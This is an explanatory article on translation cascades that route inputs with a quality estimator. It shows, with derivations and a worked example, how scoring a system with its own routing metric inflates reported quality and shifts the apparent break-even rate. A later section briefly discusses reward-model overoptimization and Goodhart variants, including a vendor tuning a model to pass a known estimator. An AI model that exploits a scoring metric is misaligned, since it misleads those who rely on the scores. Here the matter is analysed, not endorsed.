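# Using a quality estimator to both route inputs and score outputs: how selection on a metric biases its own evaluation

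## How can one metric both route inputs and score outputs?

Model routing cuts the cost of running language models by using a large, expensive model only for inputs that seem to need it and a small, cheap one for the rest. In machine translation, a system can make this decision with a quality estimator (QE metric), a learned model that scores a translation against its source text, without a human translation for reference. Researchers also use metrics of this kind to compare finished systems. So a system can use a metric to choose which model's output to keep, and researchers can later use the same metric, or a closely related one, to score the chosen outputs.

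Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Smart, not Hard*, built a translation system like this and tested it on data from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual event that supplies much of the field's test data and human ratings. In one English passage, a character asks a princess, "It's your birthday soon, isn't it?" A model with 7 billion parameters translates the passage into Spanish, and the estimator scores the translation using both the English and the Spanish. If the score is among the lowest in the batch, a 70-billion-parameter model translates the passage again, and its version replaces the first. Otherwise the system keeps the small model's translation. The system's reported quality is the average metric score of the final translations across the whole test set.

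The large model was worth paying for on the birthday passage, where a professional translator gave its version 100 points out of 100 and the small model's 33 because of awkward phrasing. On another line, a short progress update, the small model got 100 and the large one 67. A rule that could tell such cases apart would beat either model alone. But the estimator scores only the small model's translation, so routing on that score means guessing whether the large model would do better.

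### How a quality estimator learns from human ratings

The metric is trained on people's judgements of past translations. The simplest way to collect these is direct assessment (DA), in which a professional translator or other bilingual speaker scores a translation from 0 to 100. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) calls the raw scores noisy, since raters use the scale differently, and developers often rescale each rater's scores before training on them.

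Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) takes more work because professional translators mark each error and label its type and severity. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual weights as one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so a lower total is better. MQM ratings exist for only a handful of language pairs, compared with nearly 50 for DA. WMT has lately moved to a compromise, error span annotation (ESA), in which raters mark the errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. Under the WMT26 instructions (2026), raters see three systems' outputs at once.

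WMT collects human ratings to rank each year's translation systems. These ratings then become training data for new metrics, as *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) describes. Direct assessment (DA) ratings are still the most abundant source, according to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024). As a result, metrics from rival groups have often learned from the same raters.

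*CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) describes an estimator trained on such ratings. A pretrained multilingual language model takes the source and the translation as one input, and a small network on top outputs a single number ŷ. Training adjusts the whole model to reduce ½(y − ŷ)², where y is the human score. The first round of training used 657,000 rated translations in 24 language pairs and also included reference translations. The second round left the references out, so the finished model needs only the source and the translation.

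The result is useful but quite noisy. In *Scaling up COMETKIWI*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) trained versions with up to 10.7 billion parameters on more than 940,000 rated examples. Their best combination of models came first in that year's WMT competition for multilingual estimators. Its rank correlation with human scores, where 1 means an identical ordering, averaged 0.594 over eight language pairs and ranged from 0.389 for English–Telugu to 0.739 for English–Tamil. Some of the shortfall is noise in the human ratings, and the rest is metric error, the difference between a metric's score for an output and the output's true quality.

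### Why systems use an estimator at run time

A reference-based metric scores a machine translation h using the source s and a human translation of the same source, called the reference r. *Poor Man's Quality Estimation* (Zouhar, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2023) writes such a metric as f(s, h, r), whereas quality estimation has to predict the human judgement from s and h alone. The reference usually helps, but a live system does not have one, and would not need the machine translation if it did. Translation companies were already using estimators to decide whether a machine translation could go out as it was or needed a human editor, and a cascade replaces the editor with a larger model.

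The other reason is that an estimator can take much less compute than translation. The 2022 CometKiwi model that Farinhas and colleagues used has about 0.5 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the translation models on either side of it. Some estimators lack this advantage. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) describes the current state of the art in quality estimation as dependent on massive proprietary language models, and offers open models under 30 billion parameters as a competitive substitute. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) sorts good translations from bad ones with a commercial model, GPT-5.4, acting as an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade other models' outputs. Larger judges are not always better. In the *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), large language models did well at ranking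 whole systems, but reference-based baseline metrics beat them on individual segments, which is the level at which a cascade decides.

### Which metrics are related

A handful of metrics recur in this literature.

| Metric | Reads, besides the translation | Built on | Learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | reference | counts of shared words or characters | nothing |
| BLEURT | reference | neural network | human ratings |
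| COMET | source and reference | XLM-R | WMT ratings |
| CometKiwi | source | InfoXLM, later XLM-R XL and XXL | WMT ratings and a QE dataset |
| xCOMET | source, reference or both | XLM-R XL and XXL | WMT ratings, a QE dataset and synthetic errors |
| MetricX | source, reference or both | mT5, later Gemma 3 | WMT ratings and synthetic errors |

COMET, CometKiwi and xCOMET are related metrics developed around the translation company Unbabel. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework as a reference-based metric, and CometKiwi applied its training method to quality estimation. CometKiwi is even more closely related to xCOMET. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) used the architecture of the scaled-up CometKiwi, started from the same pretrained models, and trained on much of the same rating data. When a reference is available, xCOMET combines scores from three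 passes over the translation. One pass uses the source but not the reference, and its score gets one ninth of the weight, so even xCOMET's reference-based score is partly a quality estimate.

MetricX comes from Google and has a different underlying network, but it was trained on the same public pool of WMT ratings as the COMET family. A single MetricX model can work with or without a reference, so the "estimator" and the "reference-based metric" may be one set of parameters given different inputs. BLEU and chrF are the only metrics in the table that were not trained on ratings. They compare the surface of the text with a reference, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite evidence that they often disagree with human judgement, especially with MQM ratings. WMT26 still lists both as baselines, next to COMET and several recent language models.

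A small test by Zouhar and colleagues gives some sense of how much it matters that two metrics come from the same family. On English–German translations, the off-the-shelf estimator COMET-QE hardly correlated with any automatic metric except COMET, its reference-based relative. Two metrics can agree because both track quality or because both make the same mistakes, and their correlation doesn't show how much each reason contributes. COMET-QE was tracking quality to some extent, since it predicted human scores better than any other model tested.

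### Cascades, routers and the deferral rate

The system in the birthday example is a cascade, which runs the small model first and calls the large one only if a rule rejects the small model's output. A router instead picks the model from the input alone. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) covers both, along with hybrids that route groups of similar queries to a model and then check the weaker model's answers with an estimator.

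The cost of a cascade includes every model it invokes, as *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) stresses. For a deferred sentence, that cost covers a translation by the small model, a quality estimate and a translation by the large model, whereas a router's cost covers only one translation. But a router chooses a model before any translation exists, so an estimator has no output to score. Developers can instead use the metric to train the router, by scoring past outputs from both models and teaching it to predict from the input which model will score higher.

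In either design, the deferral rate η is the share of inputs that the large model answers. Farinhas and colleagues mostly fixed η in advance. They translated a batch with the small model, ranked the translations by estimated quality, and deferred the lowest-scoring share η to the large model. For systems that receive sentences one at a time, they also tried a cut-off that adjusts as scores come in, which meets the target rate only approximately.

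Plotting average quality against η gives the quality-cost curve, which runs from the small model's score at η = 0 to the large model's score at η = 1. Deferring sentences at random would, on average, give a straight line between those two points, so a useful rule must produce a curve above that line. Because the small model's output sometimes scores higher, the curve can also rise above the large model's score before falling back to it at η = 1. The break-even rate is the lowest η at which the mixed system scores as well as the large model alone.

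A cascade saves nothing if it breaks even too late. The usual approximation is that a model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it generates. For a translation of D tokens the large model alone costs 2D·N_L. The cascade costs 2D(N_S + N_QE) on every input, where N_S and N_QE are the sizes of the small model and the estimator, plus η·2D·N_L on average for deferrals. Setting the two costs equal gives the deferral rate at compute parity:

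η* = 1 − (N_S + N_QE) / N_L

With a 7-billion-parameter small model, a 0.5-billion-parameter estimator and a 70-billion-parameter large model, η* = 1 − 7.5/70, or about 89%. Below that rate, the cascade uses less compute than always using the large model; at η = 50%, it needs roughly 61% as much. With a 10.5-billion-parameter estimator, η* falls to 75%. The formula assumes both models write translations of about the same length and leaves out waiting time.

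η* can be computed without judging any translations, but the break-even rate depends on the metric plotted on the curve's vertical axis. If that metric overrates the translations the system kept, the curve reaches the large model's level too early and the cascade looks more efficient than it is.

### Other ways of letting a metric choose

Translation researchers met this problem earlier in reranking, where a system generates several translations of the same sentence and keeps the one that scores highest on a metric. In QE reranking, the metric is a quality estimator. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a reference-based metric instead. Since no reference is available, it scores each candidate using the other candidates as references and keeps the one with the highest average score.

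*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its ranking is based on automatic metrics and may therefore favour systems that used QE reranking or MBR decoding, and that a ranking by human raters will replace it. A cascade gives the metric less to choose from, because it makes one keep-or-defer decision per sentence and never uses the metric to compare the two models' translations. The resulting bias may be correspondingly smaller, but this needs to be derived and measured.

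### Four ways to score the result

The routing metric is the most convenient metric for scoring the system's outputs. It has already scored every translation the small model produced, and it needs no references, so it works on live traffic as well as on test sets. But it is also the most obviously biased choice, because when it overrates a poor translation, the system is more likely to keep that translation, and the inflated score then counts towards the system's average.

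A system can also select outputs with one metric and score them with a related one. In *Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?*, Padmanabhan (2025) had six language models retranslate English texts into six languages and used CometKiwi to choose among the new versions and the original translation. The chosen translations scored 0.0201 higher on COMET, on average, than the originals, a gain that took first place in a WMT25 competition. Padmanabhan notes that, without human evaluation, the study could not establish whether this gain reflected better translations. CometKiwi descends from COMET, so some of the gain could come from errors the two metrics share, and we can't tell how much from the score alone.

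Scoring with an unrelated metric should reduce the number of errors shared with the estimator. Farinhas and colleagues used CometKiwi for routing and MetricX for scoring to lower the risk of rewarding the estimator's mistakes. The two metrics are only partly unrelated, however, because they were trained on a common pool of ratings. BLEU or chrF would avoid that link, but both are cruder measures and need a reference translation.

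The remaining option is human evaluation, which is the most expensive. Human raters also make errors, but their errors did not affect which translations the system kept. Farinhas and colleagues expected that some bias might remain even with a different metric, so they also paid professional translators to rate both models' outputs in two language pairs.

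## Why does choosing by a score raise the average of that score?

Suppose that every translation by either model deserves 70 points, and that an estimator gives each one 60 or 80 with equal probability. The small model's average score is therefore correct, at 70. A cascade then keeps the translations that scored 80 and sends the other half of the inputs to the large model, whose translations average 70. With half its outputs at 80 and the other half averaging 70, the cascade scores 75, although its translations are no better than the small model's.

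The extra five points appear only because the estimator's errors on the two translations of a sentence are unrelated. If something in the source sentence, such as an unfamiliar name, led the estimator to give 60 to any translation of it, the large model's translations would also score 60, the system would average 70, and the bias would disappear. Real estimators presumably fall between these two cases, and a simple statistical model gives the size of the bias there.

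### Splitting a score into quality and error

For a given input, write the small model's score as m_S = q_S + e_S, where q_S is the translation's true quality and e_S is the metric's error. Across inputs, quality has variance σ_q² and error has variance σ_e². If error is independent of quality, the scores have variance σ_m² = σ_q² + σ_e². The large model's translation has quality q_L and error e_L. Its errors also have variance σ_e², and ρ is the correlation between e_S and e_L. Both models' errors average zero, so each model's average score over all inputs equals its average true quality.

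The cascade defers the fraction η of inputs with the lowest m_S. If all these quantities follow normal distributions, the cut-off is the average score plus z_η standard deviations, where z_η is the standard normal quantile of η. For example, z_η is 0 when the cascade defers half the inputs and −1.28 when it defers a tenth.

Error makes up a share σ_e²/σ_m² of the variance in scores, so when a translation scores one point above average, that share of the point is, on average, error and the rest is quality. The kept translations score above average as a group, and their total excess divided by the total number of inputs is σ_m φ(z_η), where φ is the standard normal density. Multiplying this by the error share gives (σ_e²/σ_m)φ(z_η), the amount that favourable error in the kept translations adds to the system's average.

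The small model's discarded translations had errors that were unfavourable by the same total amount, because its errors average zero over all inputs. The large model's replacements carry over a fraction ρ of that, which pulls the average down by ρ(σ_e²/σ_m)φ(z_η). Inflation is the difference between the two amounts:

inflation = (1 − ρ)(σ_e²/σ_m) φ(z_η)

The factor (1 − ρ) reflects the unfamiliar-name case. When the estimator errs in the same way on both translations, it overrates the kept outputs and underrates the deferred ones, and the two effects cancel. The factor σ_e²/σ_m grows with the size of the errors and shrinks when translations differ so much in quality that errors rarely change which ones the system keeps. The factor φ(z_η) depends on how the system splits inputs between the two models. It is zero at η = 0 and η = 1, where the system uses one model for every input and so selects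 nothing. It peaks at 0.399 when the system defers half the inputs and falls to 0.175 when it defers 10% or 90%.

### What the system really gains

A cascade can improve quality as well as scores. *RouteLMT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the quality of a two-model system as the small model's average quality plus the large model's improvement averaged over all inputs, counting zero for inputs the large model doesn't receive. The improvement on one input is q_L − q_S, and its average over all inputs, without those zeros, is δ, the large model's mean advantage.

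How the improvement varies depends on r, the slope of the large model's quality on the small model's. If the small model does one point worse than usual on some input, the large model does r points worse than usual on average, so the gap between them widens by 1 − r. Deferred inputs do tend to be ones where the small model did badly, but only a share σ_q²/σ_m² of their low scores reflects low quality. The same steps as before then give the true gain over the small model:

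true gain = δη + (1 − r)(σ_q²/σ_m) φ(z_η)

Random deferral would produce the first term, and the second is the extra gain from choosing which inputs to defer. At r = 1 that extra gain is zero. Luo and colleagues describe this possibility, noting that a hard input may be hard for both models, in which case using the large one achieves little. If r is above 1, the large model's advantage is smallest where the small model does worst, and deferring low-scoring inputs is worse than deferring at random.

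The gain on the metric is the true gain plus the inflation. This sum simplifies to δη + (1 − c)σ_m φ(z_η), where c is the slope from regressing the large model's scores on the small model's. Anyone with both models' scores can compute the sum, but can't tell from the scores how much of it is inflation, because a low c can mean that the models differ in which inputs they translate well or that the metric errs differently on their outputs.

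Luo and colleagues translated between English and Chinese and between English and Russian with models of 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and scored the output with xCOMET. As a benchmark for practical routers, they sent the large model the 30% of sentences whose small-model translations scored lowest. The large model raised xCOMET by an average of 16.73 points on those sentences, compared with 5.83 points on randomly chosen ones. The 10.9-point difference must come from better choices, favourable errors in the scores, or both, and further analysis of the same scores could not separate them.

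### A worked example

This example uses invented values. Setting σ_m = 1 makes the unit one standard deviation of the scores, and the other values are σ_q² = 0.25, σ_e² = 0.75, r = ρ = 0.8 and δ = 0.1. The correlation between score and true quality is 0.5, which is within the range that the scaled-up CometKiwi models reached against human scores, although those were rank correlations with noisy ratings. I guessed r and ρ.

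At η = 0.5, the inflation is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.399, or about 0.060. The true gain is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.399, or about 0.070, so the gain on the metric is about 0.130. The large model alone gains 0.1. The cascade therefore beats the large model on the metric while using it for only half the inputs, but its true gain is 0.030 lower.

| Deferral rate | Random deferral | True gain | Gain on the metric |
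|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.045 |
| 30% | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.100 |
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.130 |
| 70% | 0.070 | 0.087 | 0.140 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.125 |
| 100% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The estimator is useful here, since deferring by its scores gives a larger true gain than random deferral at every rate between 0 and 100%. But three quarters of its apparent advantage at each of those rates is error. That fraction equals σ_e²/σ_m² because r and ρ happen to be equal, and it would be smaller if ρ were higher than r.

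The bias distorts the break-even rate most. The cascade matches the large model on the metric at a deferral rate of about 30%, but matching it in true quality requires deferring about 94%. With the model sizes from the birthday example, deferring 30% takes about 41% of the compute of always using the large model, while deferring 94% takes about 105%. Matching the large model's true quality therefore saves no compute, although an operator who trusted the metric would expect to save more than half.

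In the deferred half at η = 0.5, the small model's translations score 0.80 below its average, but their true quality is only 0.20 below average. The large model's translations of the same sentences score 0.54 below the small model's average, and their true quality is 0.06 below it. The metric therefore shows an improvement of 0.26, while the true improvement is 0.14. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. The effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when the follow-up covers only cases chosen for their first measurement (Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson, 2005, *Regression to the mean*). A cascade meets the second condition because it retranslates only the sentences that first scored badly.

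The inflation is sensitive to ρ. With everything else unchanged, inflation at η = 0.5 falls from 0.060 to 0.015 when ρ = 0.95 and rises to about 0.30, three times the large model's full advantage, when ρ = 0. Estimating ρ requires an outside measure of quality for both models' outputs on the same inputs, such as the two sets of human ratings that Farinhas and colleagues collected.

### Scoring with a second metric

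Suppose an evaluator scores the finished translations with a different metric. The first metric still decides which translations stay, so the second metric's errors matter only to the extent that they rise and fall with the first metric's. Let γ be the covariance between the two metrics' errors on the small model's output. If those shared errors carry over to the large model's output at the same rate ρ, the variance in the formula gives way to the covariance:

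inflation on the second metric = (1 − ρ)(γ/σ_m) φ(z_η)

When γ = 0, there is no inflation, however noisy the second metric is. A crude metric with unrelated errors therefore gives an unbiased estimate, though a precise estimate may require many sentences. In the worked example, suppose the second metric's errors are as large as the first's and correlate with them at 0.5. Then γ = 0.375, and inflation at η = 0.5 halves to 0.030. Measured by the second metric, the cascade's gain is about 0.100, level with the large model. This estimate is still 0.030 too high.

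In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference when a metric, or one correlated with it for reasons other than quality, has influenced the outputs it later scores. They point out that switching metrics is a valid remedy only if the two metrics agree solely because of quality. This condition, γ = 0, is hard to check from scores. For example, they found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT on individual translations. If both sets of scores have variance 1, that correlation is equally consistent with a quality variance of 0.70 and an error covariance of 0.05, or a quality variance of 0.25 and an error covariance of 0.50. The second case would produce ten times as much inflation as the first. Farinhas and colleagues probably reduced inflation by scoring with MetricX, but nobody can say by how much without knowing γ.

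### Why reranking inflates scores more

When a system reranks K candidates, they all face the same source, so any error common to all of them has no effect on which one wins. The variances that matter are therefore those among candidates for a single input: s_q² for quality, s_e² for error and s_m² for the total. If κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, then

inflation = (s_e²/s_m) κ_K and true gain = (s_q²/s_m) κ_K

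The expected maximum κ_K is 0.56 for two candidates and 1.87 for twenty, the pool size in Pombal and colleagues' main experiments. κ_K keeps growing with K, whereas φ(z_η) in a cascade never exceeds 0.399.

These multipliers are not directly comparable, because the cascade formula uses variances across all inputs. To compare the two methods, we can rerank the two outputs from the worked example with δ set to zero. The variances within an input are (1 − ρ)σ_e² = 0.15 for error and (1 − r)σ_q² = 0.05 for quality, so s_m² is 0.20. Reranking inflates the score by about 0.19, while the cascade's inflation peaks at 0.060. The true gain is also larger, about 0.063 compared with 0.020. Reranking is better at selecting both good translations and overrated ones because it compares the two outputs directly, which a cascade never does. With twenty candidates that varied as much, inflation would be about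 0.63 and the true gain about 0.21. Twenty samples from one model may well be more alike than two models' outputs, which would make both numbers smaller.

### New test sentences and new measurements

A common remedy for selection bias is to test on data that played no part in the selection. This worked in the case Hu and Tang (2026) studied in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Their language models rewrote their own instructions, scored the rewrites on a small set of questions, and adopted the best rewrite if it beat the current version. When the set had 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on it than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang's formula for how much the best rewrite's gain is overstated has the same form as the reranking formula above. But their error comes from the chance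 selection of questions, so scoring well by chance on 16 questions doesn't make an instruction more likely to do so on others. Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias. It also cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still large.

The bias in a cascade comes from the metric's errors, so testing on new sentences does not remove it. The estimator makes errors on those sentences too, and the cascade again keeps the translations whose scores those errors inflate. In the worked example, testing on 100,000 sentences instead of 1,000 would narrow the uncertainty around 0.130, but would not move the result towards 0.070. A held-out test set is still worthwhile for other reasons, for example if the developers tuned the deferral threshold on the original data.

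A new measurement of the same translations can remove the bias if its errors are unrelated to the routing score. Running CometKiwi again doesn't help, because it returns the same score for the same text. An LLM judge that samples its answers may give a different score the second time. Using that fresh score for evaluation would remove the part of the bias that comes from random variation between runs, but not the part that comes from a consistent preference for certain phrasings. Human ratings are closer to independent, although an estimator trained on such ratings may have learned some of the raters' biases.

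### Routers that choose before any output exists

A router that sees only the input can't respond to a translation's score that happens to be too high, so its inflation comes only from metric errors it can predict from the input. Suppose a metric tends to overrate the large model's translations of long sentences but not the small model's. A router that sends long sentences to the large model will then gain more on the metric than in quality. If the metric overrates both models' long translations equally, the errors cancel, as they do in a cascade, and the router gains nothing from them. Farinhas and colleagues included an input-only baseline that defers sentences by length alone. CometKiwi deferral responds both to predictable errors and to errors specific to each translation.

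Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, makes a similar distinction for models that answer questions with some randomness. A router chooses a model before seeing the response that will be graded, so its expected accuracy on a question can't exceed the best model's probability of answering it correctly. Many benchmarks compare routers with a "hindsight oracle" that gets credit if any model's recorded answer was right. In Chen's toy example, ten models each have a 10% chance of answering correctly. Any router succeeds 10% of the time, but the oracle succeeds 65% of the time if the models' answers are independent. Chen doesn't count cascades as routers because they inspect a response before deciding whether to use it.

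This makes it safer to evaluate an input-only router with the routing metric, but not entirely safe, because a router trained on the metric's scores also learns any of the metric's errors that are predictable from the input.

### The optimizer's curse

The same bias appears in decision analysis, when people choose among projects or investments. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth exactly zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. This excess comes from selecting the highest estimate, not from the estimation method.

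The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. In a correction to their figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, up from 0.22 in their original table, so it shrinks more slowly than they first reported. At three standard deviations apart it is 0.07, and the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time, so the errors rarely change the choice. The factor σ_e²/σ_m has a similar effect in a cascade. An estimator inflates its own average less when it routes translations of widely varying quality than when nearly all of them are good.

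Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods before using it, which in the simplest case means pulling it towards the average of comparable options. For a cascade, this can correct the reported average without changing any routing decisions, because pulling all the small model's scores towards their mean by the same proportion preserves their order. But the size of the adjustment depends on the variances of quality and error and on how each is correlated between the models' outputs, which an evaluator can't learn from the metric alone.

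### Which kind of Goodhart's law is this?

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind it:

- **Regressional:** selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise.
- **Extremal:** selection pushes cases into a range where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did before.
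- **Causal:** someone intervenes in the system and breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher improves exam results by coaching pupils in exam technique.
- **Adversarial:** someone with different aims exploits the measure.

Routing fits the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model of this variant, the metric equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, and a rule accepts every case above a threshold. In a cascade, the accepted cases are the translations that are kept. Manheim and Garrabrant note that with any inexact metric, the scores of the selected cases will unavoidably overstate the goal, but that these cases are still better on average than the rest.

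When a translation scores highly, part of the reason is quality and part is error, in proportion to their variances, so choosing by score can inflate the score while still raising true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same proportion for reward models, which are trained to predict which of two responses a person will prefer. They conclude that if regressional Goodhart were the only mechanism, true quality would always rise with the score, just more slowly. In their experiments, true quality rose and then fell as they optimised harder, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better because that was true of the answers it was trained on, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

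A cascade is unlikely to reach that stage, because it chooses between only two translations, neither of them generated to raise the estimator's score. Reranking hundreds of candidates, or training a model on the estimator's scores, optimizes for the score much more strongly. A cascade could still face the adversarial variant, for instance if a vendor tuned its small model to pass a known estimator so that customers would defer less often.

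*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to calling the regressional variant Goodhart's law, on the grounds that it seems to describe only the unavoidable error of optimising an imperfect measure and that this is beside the point of the law. The objection is reasonable as advice about routing. If the estimator is the best information available and r is below 1, deferring the cases it scores lowest is still the right policy. The problem arises when someone reports the average score of the remaining cases as the system's quality.

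### When errors are not normal, or depend on quality

The direction of the bias doesn't depend on the distributions being normal. Suppose each error is the sum of a part shared by both translations and a part specific to each, and that all these parts are independent of each other and of quality. The small model's translation is then more likely to be kept when its specific error is favourable, whatever the shape of the distributions, so the system's average score is still too high. The size of the bias does depend on the shape. With skewed distributions, inflation may not peak at a deferral rate of 50%, and the formula can be quite inaccurate.

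Hu and Tang tested a normal model by using it to predict what fraction of the winning rewrite's measured advantage would hold up on other questions. Its predictions were off by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.034 for a version that used the actual distribution of effects. The normal model was too optimistic where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad. Translation models also fail badly now and then, so it may well be too optimistic for them too.

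Heavy-tailed errors can cancel the benefit of selection. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed a system that accepts only outputs scoring above a steadily rising threshold. If errors are independent of quality and their tails are light enough, the average quality of the accepted outputs grows without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. But if the errors have a heavy tail and quality has a much lighter one, average quality falls back to what it would have been without selection, because almost every extreme score comes from an extreme error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, add that over-optimising a metric can be useless or harmful, depending on the tail of its error.

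A cascade that keeps half its outputs is far from these limits, but one that defers only the lowest-scoring 1% is closer to them, at the bottom of the scale. If the estimator occasionally gives a good translation an extremely low score, these errors could make up much of that 1%. The large model's translations of those sentences would then get ordinary scores, and the metric would show large improvements even though the original translations were good.

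Independence between error and quality is the more doubtful assumption, and Kwa and colleagues write that it seems not to hold in practice for reward models. If the variables are still normal but error depends on quality, the formula becomes

inflation = Cov(e_S − e_L, m_S) φ(z_η)/σ_m

where Cov is the covariance across inputs. Inflation then depends on whether the metric favours the small model's output over the large model's more strongly on inputs where the small model scored well. This covariance can be negative, in which case the metric understates the cascade's gain. A metric that uses too narrow a range of scores, with bad translations too high and good ones too low, can have this effect. The errors might also fail to average zero. If a metric overrates the large model's style by a constant amount b, it adds bη to the reported gain, and that bias would be there even with random deferral.

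Most of the problem would disappear if the estimator's errors depended on quality in one particular way. CometKiwi is trained to minimise squared error, so the best score it could give a translation is the average human rating of all the translations it can't tell apart from that one. If an estimator gave these scores, the translations it scored 0.8 would have an average rating of 0.8, so it wouldn't overrate the kept translations on average. Its errors would depend on quality because it would score the best translations in each group too low and the worst too high. In the worked example, pulling every score three quarters of the way towards its own model's average has this effect. The reported gain at η = 0.5 then drops from 0.130 to the true 0.070, because r and ρ are equal in that example.

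A real estimator learns from a limited number of ratings, mostly of older systems. Some of the patterns it learns are accidents of that data, and others may not hold for newer models. Accidental patterns act much like the independent errors in the original formula, so some inflation probably remains. An evaluator can measure it by having people rate both models' translations and comparing the cascade's gain on those ratings with its gain on the metric.

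## What did human ratings show when a quality estimator routed translations?

Farinhas and colleagues had people rate both models' translations of the same sources. The ratings are good evidence that a quality estimator can route translations usefully. They don't show how much routing with CometKiwi inflates the cascade's CometKiwi score, because the paper never reports that score.

### The cascade's automatic scores

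The main experiment used two language models tuned for translation, Tower-v2 7B and Tower-v2 70B. The WMT24 test data covered news, social media, speech and literary text in 11 language pairs, nine of them from English. Farinhas and colleagues ran the cascade separately on the test set for each language pair and averaged the results.

The cascade's scores came from MetricX, which predicts an error total between 0 and 25, reported here as a negative number so that higher is better. The 7B model averaged −3.01 and the 70B model −2.79. With CometKiwi routing, the cascade matched the 70B model once it deferred 50% to 60% of inputs to that model. At 60%, the cascade uses about 71% of the large model's compute with the 0.5-billion-parameter CometKiwi, or 85% with the 10.5-billion-parameter version.

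The two models are only 0.22 MetricX points apart, so a small bias could shift the break-even rate substantially. The cascade closed that gap by deferring roughly 55% of inputs, an average gain of about 0.04 points for every 10% deferred. Such curves usually flatten as they rise, so the gain is probably smaller near break-even. Overstating the cascade's quality by 0.04 points, on a 25-point scale, would therefore make break-even look at least 10 percentage points earlier than it is.

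The simpler routing rules did poorly. Farinhas and colleagues tried deferring at random, deferring the longest or shortest sources, and deferring the translations to which the small model had given the lowest probability. The length and probability rules did slightly better or slightly worse than random. None of these rules was trained on human ratings, so they had little chance to share errors with MetricX. CometKiwi could share such errors, so its lead over the simpler rules could come from estimating quality better, from shared errors, or from both.

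As a precaution, the paper's appendix repeats the main plots with COMET. The 7B model scored 83.94 on COMET and the 70B model scored 84.71. The main conclusions did not change, but COMET is related to CometKiwi, so it is a weaker check on this cascade than MetricX.

### How often is the large model better?

The 70B model scored higher than the 7B model on MetricX for only 43% of inputs, and the 7B model tied or won on the rest. Farinhas and colleagues use this result to motivate the cascade, since routing would have little point if the large model were always better.

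The figure is less reliable than it looks, because some of the wins on each side are probably spurious. It counts a difference of less than 0.122 MetricX points as a tie, a threshold taken from *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024). That paper's thresholds apply to the average scores of two whole systems, where a gap of 0.122 means that human judges would pick the same winner as the metric about 90% of the time. Averaging over a whole test set smooths out most of the metric's error, but a single translation's score still contains it, so a gap of 0.122 on one sentence could easily be nothing but error.

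The human ratings include clear cases where the small model does better, such as the progress update in the first section, but how often this happens is much less certain.

### Weaker small models, live traffic and reranking

The results held up when Farinhas and colleagues changed the small model. They tried another 7B version of Tower, built on Llama-3, and two models from the EuroLLM family.

| Small model | MetricX | Inputs on which the 70B model won |
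|---|---|---|
| Tower-v2 7B | −3.01 | 43% |
| Tower-v2 7B (Llama-3) | −3.07 | 45% |
| EuroLLM 9B | −4.01 | 52% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | −4.60 | 66% |

They say the cascades with weaker small models are still competitive, but expect the break-even rate to rise as the large model wins more often. If the gap grows too wide, most inputs need the large model and the cascade saves little. Inflation should also matter less in these cases. EuroLLM 1.7B trails the 70B model by 1.81 points, so a bias of 0.04 points would barely move the break-even rate.

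The on-the-fly version also worked. It sends a first block of inputs to the small model and sets a cut-off that would have deferred the target share of them. After each further block, it recalculates the cut-off from all the scores so far. Even with one input per block, the curves looked much like those from ranking the whole test set at once.

Farinhas and colleagues also compared the cascade with QE reranking, in which the 7B model generated up to nine candidates and CometKiwi picked one. At equal compute, the cascade scored higher on MetricX. The bias is unlikely to explain this result, because reranking gives an estimator's errors more influence than a cascade does. Any errors that CometKiwi shares with MetricX should therefore have helped reranking more.

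### The human study

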